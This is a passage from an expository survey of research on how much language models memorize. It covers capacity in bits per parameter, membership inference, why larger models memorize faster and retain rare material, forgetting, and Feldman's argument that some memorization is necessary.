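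All of these researchers found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of bits stored per parameter varies. Tan and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Three adapters, each with about 37,000 parameters, stored 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1 bits per parameter, depending on which parts of the model they modified. The range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter is best treated as a rule of thumb for well-trained models.

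Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the linear pattern. They trained one-layer models on random facts, each of which links a subject and a relation to an object, and searched for the narrowest model that could recall every fact. A model's width d is the length of the vector it uses to represent each token. The width they needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts N:

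d ≈ 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

The number of facts a model can hold grows exponentially with its width. Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed this because they trained their models too briefly and did too little tuning.

The exponential growth disappears when all the parameters are counted. In these models every subject and object is a separate token with its own vector in an embedding table, so the table grows with the number of facts. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts and needed a width of about 19, which gives roughly 316,000 parameters in the table and 4,617 in the rest of the model. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues also calculate this ratio, and get between 2.04 and 2.19 for their six largest datasets. Their experiments are good evidence that tuning matters, but they are consistent with capacity growing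 linearly with the number of parameters. At a fixed precision, capacity can't grow faster than that. P parameters of b bits each have only 2^(bP) possible settings, so no model can store more than b bits per parameter.

The largest model in the table has 500 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and the evidence for larger models is only indirect. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Li tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. The share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91 percent of the variation. This is compatible with the number of stored bits growing linearly with model size, because each level of obscurity contains many more facts than the one before. Among models of the same size, newer ones did not do detectably better,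 as they should have if better training methods were steadily raising the number of facts stored per parameter.

### What happens when the text exceeds the capacity

A model can predict real text, unlike random strings, by learning general patterns as well as by memorizing. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues trained models on deduplicated web text and measured unintended memorization, the part of the saving that a reference model cannot match. They used two kinds of reference model, one of the same size trained on the entire dataset and a larger one with the best predictions overall.

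When the dataset was small, the models stored nearly everything in it, and the total amount they stored grew with each added passage. Once they reached capacity, they stored less about each passage. With still more text, the total fell too, as general patterns replaced details about particular passages. The models memorized least about any one passage, and generalized best, when the dataset was largest.

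The change shows up in the loss on new text, which rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern double descent because, in its full form, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. Others had observed it before, but Morris and colleagues measured both the data and the capacity in bits, and found that the turning point comes where the two are equal. They suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to use the same information for many passages, and that generalization consists of this sharing.

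A model with spare capacity doesn't always memorize its training data. Song and Ye trained small models on division modulo a prime number, a task with a rule that the model can discover. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorize every answer in the training set but learned the rule straight away. Only larger models memorized first and found the rule later, a delay that researchers call grokking. The delay tended to appear at around the model size where memorizing random answers became faster than learning the rule, although the match was only approximate. This situation hardly arises for large language models, because their training data exceed their capacity many times over.

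### Predicting membership inference

Morris and colleagues also used capacity to predict how well membership inference works. They tested the simplest method, the one with a loss cutoff. Its F1 score combines the share of training texts that the method catches with the share of its positive verdicts that are right. In this setting 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score followed an S-shaped curve:

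F1 ≈ ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the amount of data divided by the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues print the inverse of this ratio. However, they describe a score of about 1 for very small datasets and 0.5 for very large ones, and their constants give those limits only if r is defined as it is here. Their reported dataset sizes fit the formula if r is the raw length of the data in bits, at about 15.6 bits per token, divided by the number of parameters.

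They tested the formula on models much larger than those they had fitted it to. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and less than one training token per parameter, r is about 12. The formula gives a score of 0.95, and the measured score was 0.96. At 7 tokens per parameter, r is about 110, and the calculated and measured scores were both 0.55. The formula fits less well in the middle of the curve. Where it gave 0.75, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.71 and a 124-million-parameter model scored 0.66.

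The method is already close to useless at 7 tokens per parameter, and developers now train on far more. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, which puts it at 0.5 on the curve. For such a model, a low loss on an average passage is almost no evidence that the passage was in the training data.

### Two thousandths of a bit per token

The same model shows how little room there is for each token. If the rate of 3.6 bits per parameter holds at this size, its capacity is

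8 billion × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits,

or about 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the 15 trillion training tokens, that is

29 billion / 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits per token.

A 50-token passage would get about a tenth of a bit if capacity were divided evenly across the training data. If a model with a good general knowledge of English but no memory of the passage needs 3 bits to encode each token, then reciting the passage requires storing about 150 bits, roughly 1,500 times its even share.

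Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the first Harry Potter book, even though on these figures it seems no large model should be able to recite anything except by luck.

Training does not spread capacity evenly, so the average of 0.002 bits per token is compatible with complete recall of a small part of the data. At 150 bits per passage, the 8-billion-parameter model could store about 190 million passages in full, which would make up only 0.06 percent of its training tokens. A whole book also takes little capacity. The first Harry Potter novel has very roughly 100,000 tokens, so at 3 bits per token it would take 300,000 bits, about a millionth of the capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model.

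A model can store text that is larger than its capacity if it compresses the text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that about 8 gigabytes of the Pile are extractable from a model with 6 billion parameters, whose capacity would be only 2.7 gigabytes. But 8 gigabytes of English is about 2 billion tokens, which at 3 bits each would take up less than a third of that capacity. The extractable text probably takes up even less, because much of it consists of the same licenses and boilerplate repeated many times, and the model needs to store each only once.

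Models divide their capacity unevenly mainly because some passages are repeated more than others. Training reduces the average loss, and storing a bit about a passage with 1,000 copies lowers that average 1,000 times as much as storing a bit about a passage with one copy. Allen-Zhu and Li saw the effect of this competition for capacity when they mixed their biographies with junk text, at seven tokens of junk for every useful one. The amount that the models stored fell by a factor of 20 for facts with 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts with 1,000 exposures. When every useful text began with a special marker, similar to the name of a reliable website, the amount stored for the rarer facts fell by a factor of only 2.

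Even among passages that occur only once, models store some more fully than others. In the deduplicated web text that Morris and colleagues used, a 20-million-parameter model typically stored passages with the rarest words most fully. Of the twenty passages it stored most fully, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the dataset was mostly English. General patterns of English don't help predict such text, so storing it improves the model's predictions more.

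### Whether more data makes models safe

If capacity is fixed, each passage gets a smaller share as the data grow, but this does not necessarily protect everyone whose text is in the training set. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of whether it does in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers trained it on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion. The researchers repeated the second stage with the same data in the same order, but swapped in 7,814 documents of their own. To select these, they sorted candidate documents into closely matched pairs and randomly chose one from each pair. The developers' published model, which had not trained on the inserted documents, served as the control.

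The idea largely holds for a document that the model saw once. A single exposure made new documents easier to predict by only about 0.03 bits per token on average. Methods that used only the trained model did little better than chance at identifying the inserted documents, in line with the formula for membership inference. Even when they compared the trained model with the control model, Banaei and colleagues could identify only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others.

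This protection is weaker than it sounds. An effect of 0.03 bits per token is more than twenty times what an even division of the model's capacity would allow, probably because the documents came at the end of training, when little else could overwrite them. Documents from early in the stage had lost at least 79 percent of their peak effect by its end. Using a separate cutoff for each type of document raised the detection rate to 31 percent, but this analysis relied on a control model that no outsider would have. Evidence can also be combined across documents. With a control that differs only in the order of its training data, 14 matched pairs of documents are enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection. A publisher could therefore have good evidence that a developer used its archive without being able to prove it for any single article.

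The idea fails for repeated text. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers up to 32 times and found that the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. They could identify most of the papers individually once the number of copies reached somewhere between four and eight, again with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The 4 trillion tokens of earlier training did not prevent this. Word-for-word recall takes more repetition than detection, but 100 copies are often enough.

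The even share also depends on the size of the model. With 405 billion parameters and the same 15 trillion tokens, it would be about 0.1 bits per token, or 50 times as much as with 8 billion parameters. Larger web collections usually contain more copies of popular text. A developer who doubles the amount of web text without removing duplicates roughly doubles the number of copies of a famous speech, so the extra data does little to prevent models from memorizing the passages they recite most readily.

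## Why larger models memorize faster and keep rare material

Capacity explains why a larger model can hold more text in total, but not why it needs fewer repetitions to store any one passage. A small model also has free space, at least early in training, yet it has to train on a passage more often before it can recite it. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying memorization, describes this difference in repetitions as a consistent result in the literature. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it is odd, because training changes the weights in small steps, and it isn't obvious why having more weights would make each step leave a stronger memory.

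A model could need fewer repetitions because each one leaves more information behind, or because less of that information fades before the next one. Suppose each repetition adds w bits about a passage, and a fraction s of what the model already holds survives until the next repetition. After n repetitions the model holds

w × (1 − sⁿ) / (1 − s)

bits, which can never exceed w / (1 − s). Reciting a 50-token passage takes roughly 150 bits. With w = 10 and s = 0.95, the model gets there after 28 repetitions, and doubling w cuts this to 10. With w = 10 and s = 0.9, the total never passes 100 bits, so the model can't recite the passage however often it appears. The numbers are invented, but there is evidence that model size affects both what a repetition adds and how much of it survives.

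Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, were the first to measure memorization speed and forgetting across a wide range of model sizes. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Larger models needed fewer passes through the text before their top prediction was right for 90 percent of the tokens. Overfitting could not fully explain this, because larger models had memorized more even before their predictions on new text began to get worse. The learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, could not fully explain it either, because larger models were also faster when all sizes used the same rate. The one exception was models that fill in masked words instead of continuing a text. Among these, smaller models were faster at first, and larger ones led only at thresholds above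 60 to 70 percent. Tirumala and colleagues did not settle on a cause.

One experiment measured forgetting by training a model once on a batch of new text, resuming normal training, and tracking what share of the batch's tokens the model still predicted correctly. The share fell quickly and then leveled off, at a higher level in larger models. This is weaker evidence of better retention than it seems, because larger models would have predicted more of the batch correctly even if they had never seen it.

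Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, dealt with that problem by counting only the improvement on a training batch beyond the improvement on held-out text over the same period. Among the Pythia models, memorization was stronger and lasted longer in the larger ones. The smallest model kept no measurable trace of a batch once training had moved on. In the others, the average trace leveled off after about 25,000 further training steps.

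### Practice at memorizing

Nguyen and colleagues propose that a model gets better at memorizing with practice, and that a larger model can keep improving for longer. They tested this with 100,000 random 100-bit sequences from their capacity measurements. They ranked the sequences and showed the one at rank k with a probability proportional to 1/k, a Zipf distribution, which also roughly describes how often words occur in a language. Even with random sequences, larger models memorized a given sequence after fewer presentations, so a better grasp of language can't fully explain why they memorize faster.

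Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations to be memorized than common ones. A model sees a rare sequence less often, so by the time it memorizes that sequence, it has already memorized many others. The number of presentations needed for the sequence at rank k, n_k, fell roughly as k^(−α), where rank 1 is the most common sequence and α was about 0.7 in 12-layer models and 0.85 in one-layer models. At α = 0.7, the sequence at rank 1,000 needs about 1/126 as many presentations as the one at rank 1.

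From α one can work out how quickly memorization speeds up. Let r(t) be the number of bits that a model can memorize per training step at time t, and R(t) the total up to that time. If the sequence at rank k makes up a share p_k of the presentations, it receives about the same share of the bits. The model has memorized it at the step τ_k when that share reaches 100 bits:

p_k × R(τ_k) ≈ 100.

Let p_k be proportional to k^(−ρ), where ρ = 1 in this experiment. Since n_k ≈ p_k × τ_k, the time τ_k grows as k^(ρ−α). Now suppose that the rate r(t) grows as t^β, so that R(t) grows as t^(β+1). The left side of the equation is then proportional to

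k^(−ρ) × k^((ρ−α)(β+1)).

It has to equal 100 for every k, so the exponents must cancel. That requires (ρ−α)(β+1) = ρ, which gives

β = α / (ρ − α).

With ρ = 1, an α of 0.7 gives a β of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and an α of 0.85 gives 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Each doubling of training time would multiply the rate by about 5 in the first case and 51 in the second. The higher β is sensitive to small changes in α because α is close to 1. An α of 0.80 would give a β of 4, and 0.90 would give 9. The derivation also assumes that the model forgets nothing between presentations. Forgetting can't explain the pattern, though, because rare sequences have longer gaps between presentations, so forgetting should make them need more presentations rather than fewer.

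The exponent was nearly the same at every model size, and models differed mainly in how far the improvement continued. In a small model, n_k stopped falling at a fairly low rank, while a larger model kept needing fewer presentations for rarer and rarer sequences.

To test whether practice improves memorization, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the whole dataset with new random sequences after 40,000 steps. Accuracy dropped to chance and then rose much faster than it had at the start of training, for both common and rare sequences. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation. The new sequences shared only their format with the old ones, so the model must have learned something reusable about memorizing such sequences. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorization.

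They then looked for the part of the model that had improved. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward part, which turns that information into a prediction. By the end of training on the second dataset, the one-layer models had forgotten the first. The researchers built a hybrid from the final attention weights and the feed-forward weights saved just before the switch to the second dataset. Without further training, the hybrid predicted the first dataset better than chance. The feed-forward weights therefore hold much of the information about particular sequences, while the attention weights are at least partly interchangeable between datasets.

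Attention seems to learn a code that tells sequences apart. Nguyen and colleagues showed a model 1,000 sequences it had never trained on and used a simple classifier to identify each one from the model's internal signals. The classifier's accuracy on the output of attention was above 80 percent early in training and kept rising, while its accuracy on the output of the feed-forward part stayed well below 50 percent. Many attention heads, the units that make up attention, had come to read the same few positions in every sequence, so the feed-forward part received much the same signal throughout a sequence and could link each new bit to it. Once such a code exists, the model no longer has to learn to recognize a sequence while it stores the contents.

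To test whether the code speeds up memorization, the researchers copied models at intervals during training, froze the attention weights, and trained only the feed-forward part of each copy on new sequences. Given at most 1,000 steps each, later copies reached higher accuracy than earlier ones, and copies of larger models did better than copies of smaller ones. When they set the attention weights to zero throughout training, the models failed to learn the sequences and barely improved with practice.

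On this account, larger models memorize faster because they have more and wider attention heads, which pass more information to the feed-forward part. The evidence for this last step is weaker. In a simplified mathematical model, accuracy also recovered faster after a switch of datasets, and more heads made the recovery steeper. But that model's memory stores each sequence in full as soon as it arrives. The model can therefore show that a better code helps to find stored sequences, but not how a larger transformer stores more with each training step.

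Two findings from natural text are consistent with ordinary language models working this way. When Tirumala and colleagues put a unique identifying number in front of every training passage, a model with 125 million parameters memorized the text faster. Part of the gain came from the larger vocabulary, but using the identifiers added more, which fits the idea that telling passages apart is a bottleneck. They also found that models memorized nouns and numbers first, and suggest that these serve as natural identifiers.

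The other finding, by Lesci and colleagues, is that a batch had its strongest immediate effect early in training, while practice alone should make later batches more effective. The likely reason is that developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, whereas Nguyen and colleagues kept it fixed. Practice may still help in an ordinary training run, but the falling learning rate makes each update smaller, which can hide the benefit.

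### How common material crowds out rare material

Fast memorization is of little use if later training erases what the model memorized. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain why such erasure is more common in small models and for rare material. They start with a simplified model that learns several regression tasks at once. Each task requires certain features of the input, and the model can keep only N features in total, where N is its width. Each feature has a strength λ, the amount by which the task's loss falls if the model keeps it. No two tasks share a feature, so each feature the model keeps for one task leaves less room for features the other tasks need.

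The value of a feature to the model as a whole depends on how often its task comes up. Huang and colleagues define the utility of the j-th feature of task k as

u(k, j) = π_k × λ(k, j),

where π_k is the task's frequency. They prove that the model with the lowest average loss keeps the N features with the highest utility. The proof rests on the fact that the average loss equals the total utility of the features that the model leaves out.

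The table gives the utilities for an example with two tasks, one with a frequency of 0.95 and the other with a frequency of 0.05. In each task, the j-th feature has strength 1/j², so the strengths are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

| Feature | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

Four features of the common task have higher utility than any feature of the rare task, so a model of width four learns those four and nothing about the rare task. A model of width five also learns the rare task's first feature, which removes about 61 percent of that task's loss. Models learn the rare task's second feature only at width ten.

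The model of width four has enough room to represent the rare task's best feature if it drops its fourth feature of the common task. But dropping the common feature would raise the average loss by 0.059, and adding the rare one would lower it by only 0.050, so training doesn't reward the swap. A rarer task needs a wider model. Its first feature is learned at width 10 when the task's frequency is 1 percent, and at width 32 when it is 0.1 percent.

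The order in which a model learns tasks depends on their complexity as well as their frequency. A task whose strengths fall off slowly is complex, because its loss is spread over many features of low utility. A model may learn such a task later than a rarer but simpler one. Huang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the results closely matched the predictions for both frequency and complexity. When they extended the narrow models' training from 100,000 to a million steps, the tasks that had not fitted before still did not fit.

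The utility rule describes where training ends up. A second theorem concerns the path there, and in particular how strongly the common tasks push the model around along the way. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that a set of examples calls for. For the common tasks taken together, its size is at most

2 × √(μ₁ × δ),

where μ₁ is the highest utility among their features and δ, the residual, is the total utility of those features that the model has not yet captured. As the model learns the common tasks, δ shrinks and their gradient has to weaken. In the example, the limit for the common task is about 1.5 if the model has captured only the first feature, 0.9 after four, and 0.2 after a hundred. A wide model can get δ close to zero and still have places left over. A narrow model can't, so the common tasks keep competing for every place.

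This competition produces what Huang and colleagues call an update-and-forget loop. When the model trains on a rare example, it shifts slightly toward the feature that example needs and away from the weakest common feature. At width four, the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.059 and the rare feature has 0.050, so the shift increases the average loss. Later common examples then reverse the shift, which is called gradient interference. At width five, the weakest common feature would have a utility of only 0.038, so the model keeps the rare feature.

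For a single neuron shared by a common and a rare task, the speed of the loss can be calculated. If a rare example has moved the neuron slightly toward the rare task, then after G common examples the remaining fraction of that movement is about

e^(−2ηG),

where η is the size of a training step. With η at 0.01, about 68 percent remains after 19 common examples, 14 percent after 100, and less than a hundredth of a percent after 500. A rare task then has to start almost from scratch each time. With a second neuron, each can specialize in one task, and the loop stops.

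Huang and colleagues checked this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then giving the model all the missed examples in one batch. The total number of rare examples was the same however long the gap. In narrow models, the trace of the rare task rose with each batch and fell back to almost nothing before the next. Wide models kept part of the trace between batches, so it grew over time. Longer gaps did some harm at every width, but far more in narrow models.

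### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then tested whether language models behave the same way. They trained five OLMo models, with roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks that were very unlikely to appear anywhere else in the text.

Both tasks use 100 randomly chosen tokens, to which the researchers assigned the hidden values 0 to 99. An example consists of two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer indicates whether the first value is smaller than the second. For instance, "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a smaller value than "analyze", because "pony" is the arbitrary token for "true". In the modular addition task, the answer is the token whose value is the sum of the other two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The researchers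 trained on half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs and tested on the other half. They varied how often examples appeared, from about 1,000 in every batch of training text to one in every ten batches.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies. On the comparison task, with 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes did about equally well once they predicted ordinary text equally well, so larger models only learned the task sooner. With one example per batch, the smaller models departed from this pattern one after another, and their loss on the task stopped falling while larger models continued to improve. At that frequency, larger models also achieved a lower task loss for the same amount of computing.

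The researchers also tested the effect of gaps between examples. They kept the overall frequency of the comparison task the same but delivered the examples in bunches of up to 100 every 100 batches. Models trained with longer gaps ended with a higher loss on the task. Forgetting is a natural explanation, but bunching also replaces many separate training steps on the task with a single one, which could raise the loss even if the model forgot nothing.

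Huang and colleagues also measured gradient interference. They picked the neurons in the first feed-forward layer that mattered most for the comparison task and computed the direction of change in those neurons' weights that would improve performance on it. They then compared this direction with the gradient from training batches, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. When a batch contained the task, the similarity averaged 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, it varied widely from batch to batch whether or not the task was present.

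The difference was clearest for the ordinary text alone. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average similarity between this text's gradient and the task direction was less than 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, the average was 0.10 and the spread 0.09. Ordinary text moved the small model's task neurons along the direction the task needed, but had little effect on the larger model's task neurons in that direction. Geometry explains part of this, because two random directions are closer to perpendicular when there are more dimensions.

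The measurement is less direct evidence of overwriting than it first appears. The average was positive, meaning that ordinary text tended to push the small model's neurons toward the task, so the evidence for interference is how erratic the pushes were. The measurement also covers only one task and one layer. A stronger test would reduce interference in a small model in another way and check whether the model then learned the task.

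### From retained examples to general rules

Huang and colleagues held back 5,000 pairs from training, and a model that had only memorized its training examples would fail on them. The larger models did well on these pairs at task frequencies where smaller models did not, so they had learned the rare task's general rule as well as its examples. Modular addition was harder. Only larger models that trained on it fairly often learned its rule, and they did so some time after fitting the training examples, which is another case of grokking.

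The researchers also found the rule inside the models. In a model that had learned the comparison task, a single direction in the output of the first layer encoded the order of the 100 tokens. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, in 96 percent of cases the answer changed as the rule predicts. In models that had learned modular addition, they found the wave-like patterns that other networks use for this kind of arithmetic. Larger models developed these features sooner, and models with more of these features scored higher on the held-back pairs.

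Huang and colleagues conclude that retaining rare examples can be a step toward understanding them. In the comparison task, one example reveals almost nothing about the order of the 100 tokens, so a model has to combine many. If those examples appear far apart in training, the model must keep some trace of each until the others arrive. A small model that loses each trace never has enough of them at once to find the order. Retention therefore supports generalization, at least for rare tasks, and making a large model forget rare examples quickly might also keep it from acquiring rare skills.

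The experiments show that retention and general rules appear in the same models, but they don't quite prove that one requires the other. Some of Song and Ye's small models learned the rule for modular division without memorizing first. However, those models were trained only on that task, so no other material competed with it and there were no long gaps between examples. Feldman's theorem offers a separate argument that accurate models must memorize some rare examples, and it doesn't depend on how training proceeds. Adding more examples of a rare skill can also help a model learn it, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may take fewer resources than making the model larger.

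### Rival explanations

Other explanations of why larger models learn more predict some of the same results as interference. One is that a small model may lack the expressive power to represent a task's solution at all. This can't explain the simplified experiments, where every model could represent each task on its own. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses an idealized model in which training takes up tasks from the most to the least frequent until the parameters run out. Rare tasks come last there too, although nothing is ever overwritten, so the order in which models learn tasks is not evidence for interference. The rise and fall of the rare task's trace between deliveries is what distinguishes interference from these other explanations.

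Another account is sample efficiency, the idea that larger models simply learn more from each example and that smaller ones would catch up with more data. Huang and colleagues answer with a widely used formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = L₀ + A / N^0.46 + B / D^0.51,

where L₀, A and B are constants. More data shrinks only the last term. A small enough model therefore never reaches the loss of a large one, even with unlimited data, so there must be something in the data that only the large model learns. The argument assumes that the formula holds far beyond the range where anyone has tested it, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They regard expressive power and sample efficiency as complementary to their own account.

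Larger models may also take bigger effective steps during training. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) presents a mathematical model of training in which widening a network can raise its effective learning rate even when the developer's setting stays the same. This would make larger models memorize faster even without a better code for recognizing sequences. Tirumala and colleagues compared models at equal learning rates, but they could equalize only the setting, so their comparison does not rule out this explanation.

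### Whether size always reduces forgetting

Work on fine-tuning suggests that spare capacity matters more than size itself. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6 million parameters mostly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish while penalizing changes in their predictions on the models' own generated text. A model that had seen only 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English, while one that had seen 17,000 had to give up some of one language to gain in the other. Among models with the same loss before fine-tuning, larger ones forgot less. But replay, which means mixing in old or self-generated text, reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did.

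This fits the account by Huang and colleagues, in which a model loses rare material when common material can still use the space. It also means that a large model trained on enough data could behave like a small one. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) makes the related point that when tests give every model the same amount of new text, the largest models seem to forget little because they have received so little text for their size. After 40 million tokens of new text, loss on older material rose by 0.238 nats in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and by 0.044 in one with 12 billion. After 160 million tokens, the rises were 0.305 and 0.076. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The larger model still forgot less, but it also trained at a third of the learning rate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

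Some results count against a general law that larger models forget less. *CapTrack* (2026) compared what models lost in post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. For most abilities it found no consistent relation with size, although smaller models lost more of their skill at handling citations. In a small regression experiment, *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that forgetting first increased with model size and began to fall only once the number of parameters roughly matched what the task required. Post-training differs from the setting Huang and colleagues studied, because it replaces the old data with new data, while in pretraining the rare material keeps coming back.

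Effects that last through pretraining can also survive post-training. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, early documents had lost most of their effect by the end of pretraining, but 89 percent of the average remaining effect survived the developers' full post-training recipe. The researchers tested only one model size, so their result does not show whether a larger model would forget less.

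Both explanations also rest on evidence from models far smaller than commercial ones. Nguyen and colleagues used random bits and models with at most tens of millions of parameters. A model trained on real text has to memorize and learn reusable patterns at the same time, and they leave open whether this strengthens or weakens the effect of practice. Huang and colleagues proved their theorems for linear regression tasks that share no features. Language skills do overlap, so training on a common skill can help a rare one as well as overwrite it. Their language models had at most about 4 billion parameters. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorize faster in experiments with models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they did not test either explanation.

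## Why rare data makes some memorization necessary

Practice and gradient interference explain why larger models retain more rare text under ordinary training, but they don't show whether a better training method could reach the same accuracy with less memorization. Feldman proved that for some kinds of data no training method can, whatever the model's size or design. But the proof is about classifiers, and applying it to language models requires further assumptions.

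Feldman wanted to explain why image and text classifiers often label 95 to 100 percent of their training examples correctly but only 50 to 80 percent of new ones. These classifiers, including the most accurate ones, even fit mislabeled examples. In standard theory, this is a fault, because fitting an unusual example makes a model more complex without improving its other predictions.

### From rare kinds to memorized labels

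The argument starts from the premise that each class in a dataset is a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, show different species from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, but the rare ones, called the long tail, together make up a large share of the data. As a result, even a big dataset contains many singletons, each the only example of its subpopulation.

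The next premise is that a learner can't infer a singleton's label from the rest of the dataset. A learner that has seen sparrows and gulls may not work out that a kiwi is a bird. If it can't, it has to memorize the kiwi's label to get it right, and it will then also do better on other pictures of kiwis.

How much that helps depends on how common kiwis are. In a dataset of n examples, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of the data has a good chance of appearing once. Memorizing its label is worthwhile because roughly one new case in n will come from it. An outlier's kind is so rare that it will practically never come up again, so memorizing it is worthless. But both appear exactly once in the dataset, so the learner can't tell them apart and has to memorize both to keep the useful one.

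In one of Feldman's examples, half the data come from n/2 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n each, and the other half come from n²/2 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n² each, where n is the size of the dataset. With n = 1,000, the dataset will contain about 184 singletons from the more common group and about 500 from the rarer group, which are outliers. A learner given the frequencies could ignore the outliers, since only 0.05 percent of new cases resemble any of them. Ignoring the other 184 would affect 18 percent of new cases. Even given that about 27 percent of the 684 singletons are useful, a learner without the frequencies can't tell which ones.

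The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any other label, the best policy is to memorize it, even though some labels memorized this way will be wrong. In a common subpopulation, the other examples reveal that a label is wrong, so memorizing it only does harm.

The easiest premise to dispute is that useful and worthless singletons look alike. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticize research that lumps valid but unusual examples together with noise. They describe tests for telling the two apart, such as checking whether separately trained models agree about an example. To the extent these tests work, a learner could skip the likely outliers without losing much. In text, some outliers are easy to recognize, such as a page of garbled characters. It is much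 harder to judge from one page about a small town whether anyone will ever ask about that town.

### The cost of each skipped singleton

Feldman turned the argument into an inequality:

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[number of singletons that A mislabels].

Here err(A) is the expected error rate of learner A on new cases, and opt is the lowest expected error rate that any learner could reach with n examples. E stands for the expected value. The factor τ₁ is the cost of one mislabeled singleton:

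τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

In this formula, α is the frequency of a subpopulation picked at random. The learner may know how many subpopulations are common and how many are rare, but not which are which. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). τ₁ is the average of the frequencies weighted by this probability, so it is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once.

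The proof starts from the fact that labels carry no information about frequencies, so a new case comes from the subpopulation of any given singleton with probability τ₁. If the model mislabels k singletons, it gets an extra fraction k × τ₁ of new cases wrong. It can't make up for these errors elsewhere, because the best learner fits the singletons and also makes the best possible guesses about everything else.

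This version treats each subpopulation as a single point that can recur exactly. Real photographs don't, so Feldman adds a condition called coupling: a model's prediction on an example must usually match its predictions on the rest of the subpopulation. The extra error from each singleton the model fails to fit is then multiplied by the strength of the coupling, a number between 0 and 1. Coupling holds for methods that copy the label of the most similar training example, if each subpopulation forms a tight enough group. It also holds for certain linear classifiers. It is plausible for deep networks because they share some properties with both, but Feldman does not prove it.

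To see how much a learner's error rate can rise if it doesn't memorize, suppose there are N = 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, and the frequencies fall as 1/rank (a Zipf distribution). Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the examples are singletons. Multiplying τ₁ by the number of singletons shows that about 8 percent of new cases come from subpopulations that the learner has seen exactly once. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these cases gets nine-tenths of them wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to its error rate. Even the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15 percent, because another 17 percent of new cases come from subpopulations missing from the dataset, and it has to guess on those. With two equally common classes, guessing is right half the time, so the best possible error rate is about 8.5 percent and guessing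 on the singleton subpopulations adds about 4 points.

Ignoring singletons increases a learner's error because some come from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. If every rare subpopulation were far rarer than that, a learner could ignore all the singletons with almost no loss of accuracy, even if the dataset were full of them.

Feldman also calculated how much error increases under a partial limit, in which no example's label memorization may exceed 0.5. The table assumes ten classes, Zipf frequencies and labels that are independent of one another.

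| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1% |

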